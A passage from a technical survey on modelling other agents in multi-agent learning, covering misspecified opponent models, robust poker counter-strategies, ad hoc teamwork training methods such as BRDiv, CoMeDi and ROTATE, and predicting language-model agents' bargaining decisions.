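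A false model does no harm if it leads to the same action as the true one. Suppose the subject agent gains 3 from joining a project if the other agent cooperates and loses 2 otherwise. Joining is then worthwhile if the chance of cooperation is above 40%. The subject agent should therefore join under both the 70% candidate and the true 50%, although the candidate leads it to expect 1.5 per round when it will earn 0.5 on average.

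Suppose joining a project earns the subject agent 2 if the other agent cooperates and loses it 3 otherwise, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance of cooperation is above 60%. The true chance is 50%, and the two candidates put it at 70% and 20%. The 70% candidate is closer to the truth in relative entropy, but it leads the subject agent to join, expecting to earn 0.5 per round, when it will lose 0.5 on average. The subject agent would have done better with the 20% candidate, which would have kept it out of the project. Relative entropy measures the quality of forecasts and doesn't account for how the subject agent will use them.

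Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the subject agent's task is to choose the same action as another player once. That player alternates between left and right, starting with left. One candidate model always goes right, and the other repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then whatever weights it gives them. If its only candidate instead alternates starting with right, the agent chooses the wrong side in every round. That model keeps all the weight because there is no other candidate, so the agent never finishes the task, though it always expects to finish on the next move.

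Albrecht and colleagues prove that a subject agent with wrong candidates finishes its task just as often and just as fast as one that knows the true behaviour, provided it moves from situation to situation with the same probabilities. Checking this condition requires knowing the true behaviour, so it can help a designer who tests against known agents but not a subject agent that meets an unfamiliar one. More practically, they suggest including a candidate that learns. A model that counts what the other player does after each of its own moves would soon predict the alternation, and the weight would shift to that model.

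The random candidate that Søndberg-Jeppesen and colleagues suggested is an even simpler protection. In the first example it is exactly right, and after 25 cooperations in 50 steps it would be ahead of the 70% candidate by 78 to 1. Even when the random candidate is wrong, a gain in its weight is a sign that none of the detailed candidates fits.

### Rejecting a model

The posterior compares candidates only with each other, so it cannot reveal that they are all bad. A statistical test can, because it compares a model with the observed history. If the 70% candidate were true, the chance of 25 or fewer cooperations in 50 steps would be only about 0.24%. Counting cooperations is enough here because this candidate predicts the same probability at every step. Most behavioural models change their prediction at every step, and the test has to allow for that.

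Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, solve this by having the model generate the data for comparison:

1. After each step, draw an action from the model's own probabilities for that step. This builds an imaginary record alongside the real one.
2. Score both records by how well they suit the model. One score divides the probability that the model gave to the chosen action by the highest probability it gave to any action, and averages this over the steps.
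3. Subtract the imaginary record's score from the real one's, and average this difference over all the steps so far.
4. Draw 50 more imaginary records from the model and work out the same difference for each, to see how large a difference chance produces.
5. Fit a skew-normal curve (a bell curve that can lean to one side) to these 50 results. Reject the model if the curve's height at the real difference is below 1% of its peak.

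In the first example, the model's score is 1 when the agent cooperates and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 when it refuses. An agent that really cooperated 70% of the time would average 0.83, but the real agent averages 0.71.

The experiments simulated 1,000 encounters of 10,000 steps each between agents whose action probabilities were random at every step. The subject agent's model of the other agent was right in half of them. The test made the correct decision nearly all the time with 2, 10 or 20 possible actions, and each round took less than 10 milliseconds. A score that compared only overall action frequencies failed, because frequencies even out over time, so all random agents end up looking alike. Combining it with one of the other scores fixed this, though sometimes slowly.

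The test did less well with agents that reacted to the other player. It seldom rejected correct models, but it accepted many wrong ones. Some of these agents followed decision trees, and a wrong tree will pass any test of the interaction history if it differs from the true one only on branches that play never reached. Accuracy for the trees improved a great deal when the subject agent played at random, because it then visited more branches. Accuracy stayed fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities.

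Choosing actions at random can also increase losses. In the online poker test, Nguyen and colleagues had their library-free method choose at random in a tenth of its decisions. Against opponents outside the library, its average loss rose from 0.49 times to 1.4 times the loss from assuming random play.

The test is also slow compared with the updating, and its averaging in step 3 gives early observations more weight than later ones. By a rough calculation using the score in step 2, the test takes about 95 steps to reject the 70% candidate, by which time the odds in that candidate's favour are about 400,000 to 1. In a short encounter, the subject agent will have acted on the false model long before then. After a rejection, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that the agent build another model or fall back on a "maximin" strategy, which maximises its worst-case payoff.

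### Disagreement as a warning

Large disagreement between the candidate models can indicate that the subject agent lacks the data to choose between them. But the agent should not measure the disagreement with posterior weights, because the weighted disagreement shrinks as the agent becomes sure of one model, even a false one. In the first example, the variance between the candidates' forecasts is 0.0625 under equal weights, but the weighted variance falls to 0.0003 when the odds reach 900 to 1. Separately trained networks that keep equal weights avoid this problem.

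A predictor also has to distinguish disagreement between models from randomness in the modelled agent. If two models both give a 50% chance of cooperation, the next action is hard to predict, but the models agree. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, at least one is badly wrong, and more observations will help show which. Statisticians call uncertainty from the agent's own behaviour aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic.

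Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to handle both in *Uncertainty-Aware Opponent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They extend LIAM, the encoder and decoder that Papoudakis and colleagues trained to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions. One recurrent encoder feeds two decoders, a deterministic one that predicts the other agent's exact observations and actions and a probabilistic one that predicts a distribution over them. A second encoder and decoder learn how the subject agent's surroundings respond to its actions while the other agent is present, by predicting the subject agent's next observation and reward. The policy receives the summaries from both encoders, and a penalty discourages abrupt changes in the combined summary between steps.

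The two decoders are called an ensemble, but the subject agent discards both after training, as LIAM does. It therefore never compares them during play, and nothing in the design would make it distrust its model. The ensemble is meant to produce a better summary.

The opponents in the tests made mistakes at a controlled rate:

| Setting (λ) | Chance of an unexpected action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4% |
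| 2 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 0.43% |

With ten opponents in each of three kinds of game (cooperative, competitive and mixed), the method got higher rewards than LIAM and three other methods at λ = 1 and λ = 2, and its lead was larger with the more erratic opponents. It also did best in the cooking game Overcooked, where its partners were models built from records of human play. Removing either decoder lowered the rewards. Yang and colleagues report the rewards only as graphs of the agents' training with these opponents. The results are good evidence that the design can handle noisy behaviour, but weak evidence about behaviour that the networks have not encountered, which is the problem with misspecification.

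### Trusting a model as far as the data go

In poker, a best response to a wrong model can lose heavily, while an equilibrium strategy is safe but ignores what the subject agent knows about its opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) finds a compromise by solving an altered game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play as it likes. If p is 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response. If the model is correct, every value of p in between gives the highest possible winnings for the risk taken.

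Johanson and Bowling later showed how this fails when the model comes from a limited record. They used a version of two-player Texas hold 'em simplified to 6.45 billion game states. The opponent, a program called Orange, played slightly too aggressively, and a perfect response could beat it by 28 thousandths of a bet per hand. With a model built from a million hands, raising p kept increasing the winnings against the model but eventually reduced them against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, a higher p made the response riskier and less profitable.

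Much of the trouble came from situations missing from the record, where the model assumed a call. The million hands came from games against Probe, a program that never folds and so reaches every situation its opponent is willing to enter. A million hands of Orange playing itself were useless because they left out situations that a different player would bring about.

Data-biased responses replace the single p with a separate confidence for each decision point. One version sets the confidence to n/(n + 1), up to a chosen maximum, where n is the number of times the opponent acted there. After three observations, the opponent in the altered game has to follow the model 75% of the time. With no observations, it is free to do whatever hurts the subject agent most, so the subject agent doesn't have to guess what the opponent would do there.

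In the joint project that earns 2 or loses 3, one observed cooperation gives a confidence of 50%, so the subject agent plans for a 50% chance of cooperation and stays out. After two cooperations out of two, it plans for a 67% chance and joins. Johanson and Bowling prove that in general this rule is the best worst-case choice for an agent that allows any prior worth at most one imaginary observation per decision point.

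The new responses no longer overfitted, even with a maximum confidence of 100%, as long as confidence grew gradually or started only after ten observations. They still overfitted when confidence reached 100% after a single observation. With 100 or 1,000 hands, the gains were tiny, but the extra risk was also small as long as the maximum stayed below 100%. Records of Orange playing itself became useful, though less so than records of Orange playing Probe.

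These gains are small compared with the swings caused by luck in the cards. Johanson and Bowling estimate that it can take over a million hands to detect a difference of 10 thousandths of a bet. They also built the models from hands in which both players' cards were visible, so they avoided the problem of cards that stay hidden after a fold. Assuming the worst wherever data are missing makes sense against an opponent but would make the subject agent needlessly suspicious of a partner.

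*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that methods like these have to solve the whole game, which is impossible for the largest games. It also describes a rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm for repeated games. The subject agent tracks how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that, so if its model is wrong, it can lose only those gains.

### Training against several adversaries

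The subject agent can also prepare for unfamiliar behaviour before the encounter. Shen and How (2019), in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games*, trained an officer to stop a disguised traveller on an 8-by-8 field. The traveller is equally likely to be an ally or an enemy. The officer's reward is 10 for tagging an enemy and -20 for tagging an ally. The officer can watch where the traveller goes, and can also use a probe that identifies the traveller correctly 80% of the time, with a larger penalty for each successive probe. An enemy may run straight for its base, or head for the ally's base first and turn away once it is too close to the river to catch.

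The officer trained against an ensemble of four enemy policies, from short-sighted to far-sighted, that were learning to beat it at the same time. To update its belief about the traveller, it used a single network that imitated the average of the four. Evolutionary mutation of the policies added variety, and a search procedure added, removed and swapped members of the ensemble. The procedure scored each change by training a fresh opponent against the frozen officer, with a penalty for larger ensembles.

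The final evaluation also used a new opponent trained specifically to beat the finished officer, so the officer faced behaviour from outside its training set:

| Officer trained against | Reward in training | Reward in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One opponent | −11.8 | −16.5 |
| An ensemble, without the search | −15.0 | −15.6 |
| An ensemble, with the search | −13.2 | −14.4 |

The officer that trained against one opponent did best in training and worst in evaluation. In a related comparison, the officer did much worse against a new opponent than against its training opponent, even though both had the same settings, because training runs with the same settings can produce different policies.

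The benefit depended on the officer's explicit belief about the traveller. When Shen and How replaced that belief with a recurrent network, the officer scored −17.7 with the full ensemble method, slightly worse than the −16.8 it scored with one opponent. The study covers one small game. Its tables give averages without their spread, so the one-point differences may be partly due to chance. Averaging four policies into one also loses information. If half the enemies run and half feint, the average model assigns a probability of up to one half that a traveller who has feinted for five steps will run on the sixth.

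### An agent that changes

A fixed set of candidates can also fail when the modelled agent stops following the candidate that fitted it. Suppose the agent cooperates 70% of the time for 50 steps and then switches to 20%, and both behaviours are in the candidate set. The first 50 steps build up odds of about 10^12 to 1 for the 70% candidate, and the new evidence takes another 55 steps on average to cancel them.

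The usual remedy is to let old evidence fade, for example by shrinking the logarithm of the odds by a fixed share before each new observation. A shorter memory reacts faster but makes more mistakes while nothing is changing:

| Share of the old evidence kept at each step | Steps to notice the switch, on average | How often the wrong candidate leads before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | almost never, after the first few steps |
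| 90% | 7 | about 1% of the time |
| 70% | 2 | about 10% of the time |

The best setting depends on how often the agent changes and how different its behaviours are. If it changes every five steps, even the shortest memory in the table is out of date much of the time. The problem is worse with a policy tree instead of a single probability, because evidence about rarely visited branches will have faded before it is needed again. The 2015 thesis *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* describes an experiment with people in which Albrecht also used posteriors that weight the evidence by time.

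A subject agent does not need to forget old evidence if one of its candidate models can describe how the other agent's behaviour changes. For example, a poker player who starts bluffing after two losses follows a single fixed rule, so a subject agent that has this rule as a candidate should keep all the old evidence.

The hardest case is an opponent that changes in response to the subject agent. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) studies a player who tries out strategies in practice games, decides when to stop, and then picks one for the game that counts or declines to play. Each practice game shows the player how well a strategy works, but it also reveals the strategy to the opponent, who may then fix the weakness it exploits. A strategy that won its first eight practice games may therefore have less than an 80% chance of winning the next one, and playing ten more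 to check could lower that chance further.

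## Diverse partners and cooperation with strangers

Unlike an opponent, a partner that shares the subject agent's reward has no reason to exploit that agent's weaknesses, but the two can still do badly together if each wrongly predicts how the other will act. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that cooperates well with partners it has never trained with and cannot consult beforehand. For example, a warehouse robot may have to work alongside robots from another manufacturer.

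### Private conventions

Researchers often train a team by self-play, in which the agents learn by playing together and adapt to one another. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, explain why such agents fail with newcomers. In the cooking game Overcooked, two chefs put onions into pots, fill dishes and deliver them. Self-play may produce a pair in which one chef always brings the onions from the right. If a person brings them from the left, the other chef is in a situation it never saw in training and may not react sensibly. Sarkar and colleagues call such an arrangement a convention, an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Left and right can work equally well, so an agent can't learn from the reward which one a stranger will use.

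The common remedy is to use the candidate set as training partners. The designer builds a varied population and trains the subject agent with partners drawn from it at random. The subject agent is not told which partner it has, but its policy can depend on the episode so far, so it learns to work out how to respond from the partner's early actions. After training, it has a single policy and needs no list of candidates or explicit posterior. The method of Ribeiro and colleagues is closer to those in the earlier sections, because it identifies a known team and mixes its stored responses.

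Some tasks leave no time to adapt within an episode. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that simultaneously grab one of two objects each and succeed only if they grab different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. No policy can do well with both, because the subject agent has to choose before seeing its partner act. If the task were repeated, one attempt would be enough to tell the two partners apart.

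### Partners that call for different replies

As with candidate models, a training population is only useful if it covers the behaviour the subject agent will meet. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, point out that partners can behave very differently and still teach the subject agent the same response. Suppose two agents earn a reward by meeting at landmark A or landmark B. If the subject agent trains with six partners that all go to A by different routes, its best response to each is to go to A, and it will go there even when a new partner heads for B.

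Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial, meaning that a single response earns the maximum, or close to it, with both partners. Partners differ in the way that matters, called best-response diversity, if they require different responses. This idea is close to value equivalence, used earlier to merge candidate models, but here it guides the choice of which partners to create.

Sarkar and colleagues show that a diversity measure that ignores reward can miss a good convention. In their game, two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many mutually compatible conventions lead to one good outcome, while a single convention, incompatible with all of those, leads to the other. A method that rewarded differences in action probabilities typically found only conventions leading to the first outcome, because there were so many of them. When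 Sarkar and colleagues instead rewarded a second convention for being incompatible with the first, it consistently reached the other outcome.

### BRDiv

Rahman and colleagues turn best-response diversity into a training objective called BRDiv. It trains K partners and K responses together, one response for each partner. C_ij is the average return when partner i plays with the response trained for partner j. These numbers form the cross-play matrix. The matched pairs are on its diagonal and the mismatched pairs are everywhere else. The objective is to maximise

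Σ C_ii + Σ (C_ii − C_ij) + Σ (C_ii − C_ji),

where the last two sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum rewards partners that do well with their own response. The second rewards a partner for doing worse with somebody else's response, and the third rewards a response for doing worse with somebody else's partner.

One of their test games, Cooperative Reaching, shows how the terms trade off. Two agents on a 5-by-5 grid earn a reward when they stand on the same corner. Two of the corners pay 1 and the other two pay 0.75. Suppose K is 4 and mismatched pairs that go to different corners earn nothing:

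| Where the four partners go | Sum of matched returns | Sum of mismatched returns | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to each corner | 3.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Two to each corner that pays 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| All four to the same corner that pays 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The objective is highest with one partner per corner, including the two poorer corners. But if a corner's reward were below 3/7 (about 0.43), the objective would be higher with a second partner at a good corner instead, and the subject agent would be unprepared for a stranger who preferred the poor corner.

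The training loop works as follows:

1. Let partners play with their own responses, and with the responses trained for other partners.
2. Train one shared network, the critic, to estimate the return of every possible pair from these games.
3. For each recorded step, replace the critic's estimate for that pair with a better one, based on the rewards that actually followed. Work out how much this changes the objective.
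4. Make the two agents' actions more likely if the objective went up, and less likely if it went down.
5. Discard the records and repeat.

In games between mismatched agents, step 4 encourages actions that lower the reward.

Rahman and colleagues compared BRDiv with training each partner independently and with two methods that reward partners for behaving distinguishably. They gave each population to the same learning method, which keeps a best response to each training partner and infers which of them a new partner resembles. BRDiv produced the best learners in Cooperative Reaching and in a foraging game where two agents together collect three objects. The objects can be collected in six orders, and BRDiv's six partners covered all of them. In these two games, a population's diversity by the BRDiv measure correlated strongly (0.77 and 0.80) with how well the learner did with unfamiliar hand-written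 partners.

BRDiv did worse than its rivals with hand-written partners in the third game, a kitchen task. The partners BRDiv generated for training were too good, finishing the dish in 17 to 20 steps when paired with their own best responses, so the learner was unprepared for partners who could do only part of the job. The rival methods generated clumsy partners, some of which repeatedly put an item down and picked it up again, or stopped working, and these gave the learner more useful practice.

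Fictitious co-play deliberately includes weak partners. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained several agents by self-play, saved copies of each at various points in training, and then trained the subject agent with all the copies. In a cooking game, the subject agent scored significantly higher with new agents and with people than agents from ordinary self-play did. It also outscored agents trained with a model of human play, although it used no human data. The method does not explicitly reward diversity, so the partners' conventions vary only as much as separate training runs happen to differ.

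### Partners that sabotage the game

An objective such as BRDiv's rewards a partner for scoring poorly with a response policy trained for a different partner. The partner can do this by following a convention that the policy doesn't fit, as the method intends. It can also detect that it has been paired with the wrong policy and sabotage the game.

Sarkar and colleagues describe how this happens in Overcooked. One chef starts by putting a plate in an odd place, and its matched partner has learned to pick it up. If the plate stays there, the chef stops working for the rest of the episode. They call the opening move a handshake. It barely lowers the score in matched games, but it makes the chef look incompatible with everyone else, even partners who cook the same way. A subject agent that trains with such partners learns signals that no stranger will use, and otherwise gets too little reward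 to learn much.

Their own method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. Each new convention is trained to get a high reward when its members play together and a low reward when they play with the most compatible earlier convention. To prevent sabotage, CoMeDi adds mixed play. A mixed-play episode begins with a random number of steps in which the players' actions come from a mixture of matched and mismatched play. It then switches without notice to matched play, and the new convention is trained to get a high reward from that point on. After a failed handshake, the partner can't tell whether it is in a mismatched game or a mixed-play episode, so sabotaging the rest of the episode would often lower its own reward.

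They tested the weight on mixed play in a game where two players move along a line of five spaces. The players score by landing on the same space, and the game ends with a large penalty if either steps off the line. The table shows how the second convention behaved after a first had been trained by ordinary self-play:

| Weight on mixed play | Score in matched play (best possible: 2) | Mismatched games in which a player stepped off | Mismatched games with a perfect score |
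|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed play, the players jumped off the line in one out of six mismatched games. When mixed play was weighted too heavily, the second convention became more like the first. The designer therefore has to find the right weight by trial, and it may differ from game to game.

Sarkar and colleagues then had 25 people play Overcooked with four agents. The average score was 3.68 with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with the same method without mixed play, 2.24 with an agent trained on partners that differed in their action probabilities, and 2.08 with a plain self-play agent. Pairs of people that included an expert averaged 3.25. Sarkar and colleagues also matched each person's games to the most similar of the eight CoMeDi conventions. They found that 20 of the 25 people mainly followed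 the first, which is the plain self-play convention, yet the self-play agent scored lowest. Nobody stuck to one convention throughout, so CoMeDi's advantage probably came more from coping with departures from the usual convention than from knowing a different one for each person.

Wang and colleagues' method, ROTATE, builds its population of partners during training. It alternates between training a new partner that exposes the subject agent's current weaknesses and training the subject agent with all the partners so far. The new partner maximises the subject agent's cooperative regret, which is what a best response would earn with that partner minus what the subject agent earns.

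Choosing partners that give the subject agent high regret can also favour partners that sabotage the task. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but halts for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The partner that responds best to it keeps its distance, so the robot counts as competent. A subject agent that comes too close earns nothing, so its regret is high, even though no partner could finish the dish once the robot has halted. Requiring partners to be competent from the start of the game doesn't rule this robot out.

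ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the states that come up in training, including those the subject agent reaches by mistake. This lowers the score of a partner that halts, because its best response can then earn less from that state. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantees a minimum competence, which rises with the weight on competence. If the two competence terms have a total weight of 2, the partner is guaranteed at least half of the way from the worst return to the best, and with a weight of 8 at least 80% of it. The guarantee is for an average over visited states, so a partner could still sabotage play in a few rare ones.

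They tested the idea in a five-step game where each player picks one of three actions, one of which ends the game with a loss. The other two actions give four combinations that let the game continue, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 situations where a player must choose. Partners trained on regret measured from the start of the game chose the losing action almost every time in more than a third of these situations, while ROTATE's partners hardly ever chose it.

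ROTATE got the highest average return in five of six foraging and cooking tasks, each tested with 9 to 13 unseen partners. The exception was a kitchen where each chef has everything needed to work alone. In another kitchen, putting a moderate weight on the competence of training partners gave better results with strangers than a high weight, so the most helpful partners were not the best ones for training. In the foraging game, more weight on competence was always better.

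### The JaxAHT benchmark

These results come from groups that tested their own methods on unseen partners they chose themselves, sometimes with different amounts of training. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark, compares ten algorithms under common rules. It comes from the University of Texas at Austin, as does ROTATE.

The comparison uses five tasks: the foraging game on a 7-by-7 and a 12-by-12 grid, two Overcooked kitchens, and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The unseen partners include hand-written programs, agents trained by several algorithms and, for foraging and Overcooked, policies derived from records of human play. The researchers collected the foraging records themselves and kept 1,299 games.

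A weak partner limits how high any agent can score, so the benchmark divides the subject agent's return by an estimate of what a best response would get with the same partner. If the best response gets 20 with a strong partner and 8 with a weak one, returns of 15 and 6 both count as 75%.

For almost every algorithm and task, the researchers tried 140 settings and picked the best one on a separate group of partners. Methods that generate their own partners then trained for 195 million steps, or 390 million in the harder kitchen. Such tuning takes a lot of compute, and the results varied widely with the settings, so some methods may have won earlier comparisons because they were better tuned.

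ROTATE, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi were the strongest algorithms overall, and each came first on at least one task. Fictitious co-play did well even though its lack of diversity was one reason for inventing the other two. Methods that build a population before training the subject agent did notably worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one, while the other methods did about equally well on both.

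#### Does it help to model the partner explicitly?

The benchmark also compared three ways of training the subject agent on a given population. The simplest uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a network that has memory. LIAM also learns to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions. MeLIBA learns a summary of the partner in a different way and bases its policy on that summary.

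In the foraging game, all three methods did about equally well. In the small version of Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than the plain method. In Overcooked, MeLIBA was clearly the best, and LIAM beat the plain method in one of the two kitchens. The researchers explain this by the roles that partners take in Overcooked. If one chef fetches onions, the other should deliver dishes, so the best reply changes sharply with the partner. In the other games, they suggest, a network with memory may learn what it needs from the reward alone, and the extra task of predicting the partner interferes with learning to play well. This explanation fits the results, but the benchmark included only two kitchens and did not test the explanation by varying roles within a single game.

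*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) found that learning to predict a partner's actions helped more when the signal of the partner's goal was less informative. The paper changes Cooperative Reaching so that each agent earns a reward at only some of the corners, and adds a central space that gives a reward of only 0.2 but that an agent can use alone. The subject agent receives a noisy signal of its partner's goal and has to decide whether to attempt cooperation.

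#### The best response is hard to find

To estimate the best-response return for each unseen partner, the researchers trained a new agent with that partner alone for 10 million steps. They then tested every such agent with every partner and used the highest return with each partner as the estimate. Some agents trained with whole populations beat these estimates, even though they had never trained with those partners. Learning from scratch with a single partner can be hard, and an agent that has already learned to cooperate with many others has an advantage.

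Underestimating the best return inflates the normalised scores. If the true best return is 20 but the estimate is 16, a subject agent that earns 12 gets 75% instead of 60%. The researchers raised an estimate whenever an agent beat it, which reduces the problem, but the true maximum may still be higher.

Errors in these estimates may also mislead training, because BRDiv and ROTATE both rely on learned best responses. If ROTATE's estimate is too low, the regret looks too small, and the method may pass over a partner from which the subject agent could have learned. Wang and colleagues found errors in their learned best responses, but no consistent tendency to be too high or too low. The difference may arise because ROTATE trains each response together with its partner, whereas the benchmark trained responses to partners that were already finished.

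### Adapting from the record alone

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested a different way to get an agent that adapts. In-context reinforcement learning uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which reads the record of its own play and is supposed to improve from one episode to the next without any change to its weights. Algorithm Distillation trains the transformer to imitate the process of improvement, using the records of learners that started out random and became good. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from a record of the current task. Both methods had done well on single-agent tasks.

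Jing and colleagues used a harder version of Overcooked in which each chef sees only its surroundings, the recipe changes after each delivery, and wrong dishes cost points. The training data held about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners, produced by methods that included fictitious co-play, BRDiv and CoMeDi. The partners in the test were hand-written programs of four kinds, ranging from some that contributed very little to some that could do the whole job alone. Each partner stayed the same for 100 episodes. The table gives average returns:

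| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners in familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners in new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Returns did not rise over the episodes, so the agents were not learning about their partners. Bigger networks, longer records and access to the partner's actions did not change this. Neither did training the agents to maximise return directly instead of imitating actions.

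The averages are weak evidence of how well the agents cooperated. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both methods scored 40 with the self-sufficient partners, and random play scored within a few points of that. In the same kitchens, both methods scored zero with the two least helpful kinds of partner. The zeros could mean that the agents failed to adapt or that little was possible with such partners, and dividing by the best response's return would help to distinguish these explanations. The flat returns over time are stronger evidence of failure, as is the result in one wide kitchen, where both methods lost points and random play lost none. The test was also severe, since every training partner was a trained network and every test partner was a hand-written program.

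### Partners that can adapt too

A subject agent trained with partners that each follow one convention learns to follow. It has no reason to suggest anything better, because no partner in training would have gone along with it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, consider partners that know several conventions but not all of them, like a cook who can take over some stations in a kitchen and not others. Their method builds such partners:

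1. Train a population by self-play, so that each partner follows one fixed convention.
2. Pair every partner with every other, and group those that do well and badly with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
3. Pick a few of the conventions at random, and train an adaptable partner with members of those groups only. Repeat this with other selections.
4. Train the subject agent with both the fixed and the adaptable partners.

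If self-play produces one convention far more often than the others, a subject agent trained on the raw population rarely encounters the others. Drawing a convention first and then a partner from its group corrects this. In a matrix game with a very unbalanced population, this method raised the return by up to 40%.

The subject agent produced by step 4 sometimes refuses to go along with its partner at first, to find out whether the partner will switch to a convention with a higher reward. Suppose the partner's current convention yields a reward of 0.4 a round, a better one yields 1, and testing takes three rounds in which the pair gets no reward. Over 20 rounds, going along with the partner yields 8. Testing yields 17 if the partner switches and 6.8 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance of switching is above about 12%. Over five rounds, testing is never worthwhile, because even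 if the partner switches, the two remaining rounds yield only 2, the same as five rounds of the old convention.

Sriraman and colleagues tried the method in three games: a repeated game of choosing matching actions, one where two agents have to meet at one of six landmarks, and Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object with a choice of tools. The table gives normalised returns for the versions in which every convention pays a different amount, with the best rival in each case:

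| Game | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best rival | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Landmarks | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The rival methods, which included fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, did badly with adaptable partners in Task-Relay because each agent kept waiting for the other to commit. The adaptable partners in the table were generated in the same way as those used in training, which favours ConventionPlay, but Sriraman and colleagues report the same pattern with hand-written partners.

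Sriraman and colleagues report that testing fixed partners lowered performance by 0 to 5%. The loss was somewhat larger in Task-Relay when only some conventions gave higher rewards than others, with ConventionPlay scoring 74.3 and the best rival method 81.3. In the matching game, most rivals adopted a fixed partner's convention within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay waited three to six. The researchers also tested adaptable partners that settled on their latest action after a set number of rounds. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the best rivals when these partners settled early, but its lead grew the longer they remained adaptable.

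## Language-model agents as predictors and as the ones predicted

The partners and opponents so far were mostly small programs, trained networks or people. A stranger may now also be a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) to choose its actions. A shopping agent that haggles with an unknown seller's agent sees its offers and messages, but not its model, instructions or hand-written rules. If the shopping agent also runs on a language model, it could ask that model what the seller's agent will do next.

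### Sixteen games with a stranger

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) measures how well a predictor can forecast an unfamiliar agent's decisions after seeing between 0 and 16 of its complete games. The paper uses two types of game. In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum such as $10,000, each time with a written message, and in most versions delay makes the sum worth less to them. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one item, and either can walk away. The predictor estimates whether the modelled agent will accept the current offer and what it will offer next.

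The training data came from 13 source agents that had played more than 60,000 games. These agents were language models from six providers, all given the same instructions. The agents to predict came from a student contest in December 2025. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but each team added its own prompts, rules and code. Shapira and colleagues counted every version a team entered as a separate agent, so the 91 agents from 34 teams were not all independent designs.

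The method treats prediction as filling in a table:

1. Write one row for each decision. Its columns hold numbers that describe the game, such as the round, the current offer and the last five offers and replies.
2. Turn the messages of that round into a short list of numbers and add them as columns.
3. Have a small language model, called the Observer, read the public state of the game and the dialogue. Its prompt ends at the point where the decision would come. Discard its answer, and add a compressed copy of its internal activations to the row.
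4. Add columns that mark which agent made the decision.
5. Give a table-based predictor up to 3,000 rows from the source agents and all the rows from the new agent's past games. Ask it to fill in the missing decision in a new row.

The table-based predictor, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on many tables. It takes the completed rows as input and makes its forecast without changing its weights. The Observer never receives the new agent's past games, so all adaptation to that agent takes place in step 5.

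Shapira and colleagues scored the accept-or-reject forecasts by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of acceptance to a randomly chosen offer that the agent accepted than to a randomly chosen one that it turned down. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows how AUC changed with the number of past games. Gemma and Qwen3 are small Observer models. In the last column, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the past games and made the forecast itself.

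| Past games | Bargaining, Gemma | Negotiation, Gemma | Negotiation, Qwen3 | Negotiation, Gemini prompted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.666 | 0.738 | 0.808 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 0.754 | 0.794 | 0.833 | 0.684 |
| 8 | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.852 | 0.785 |

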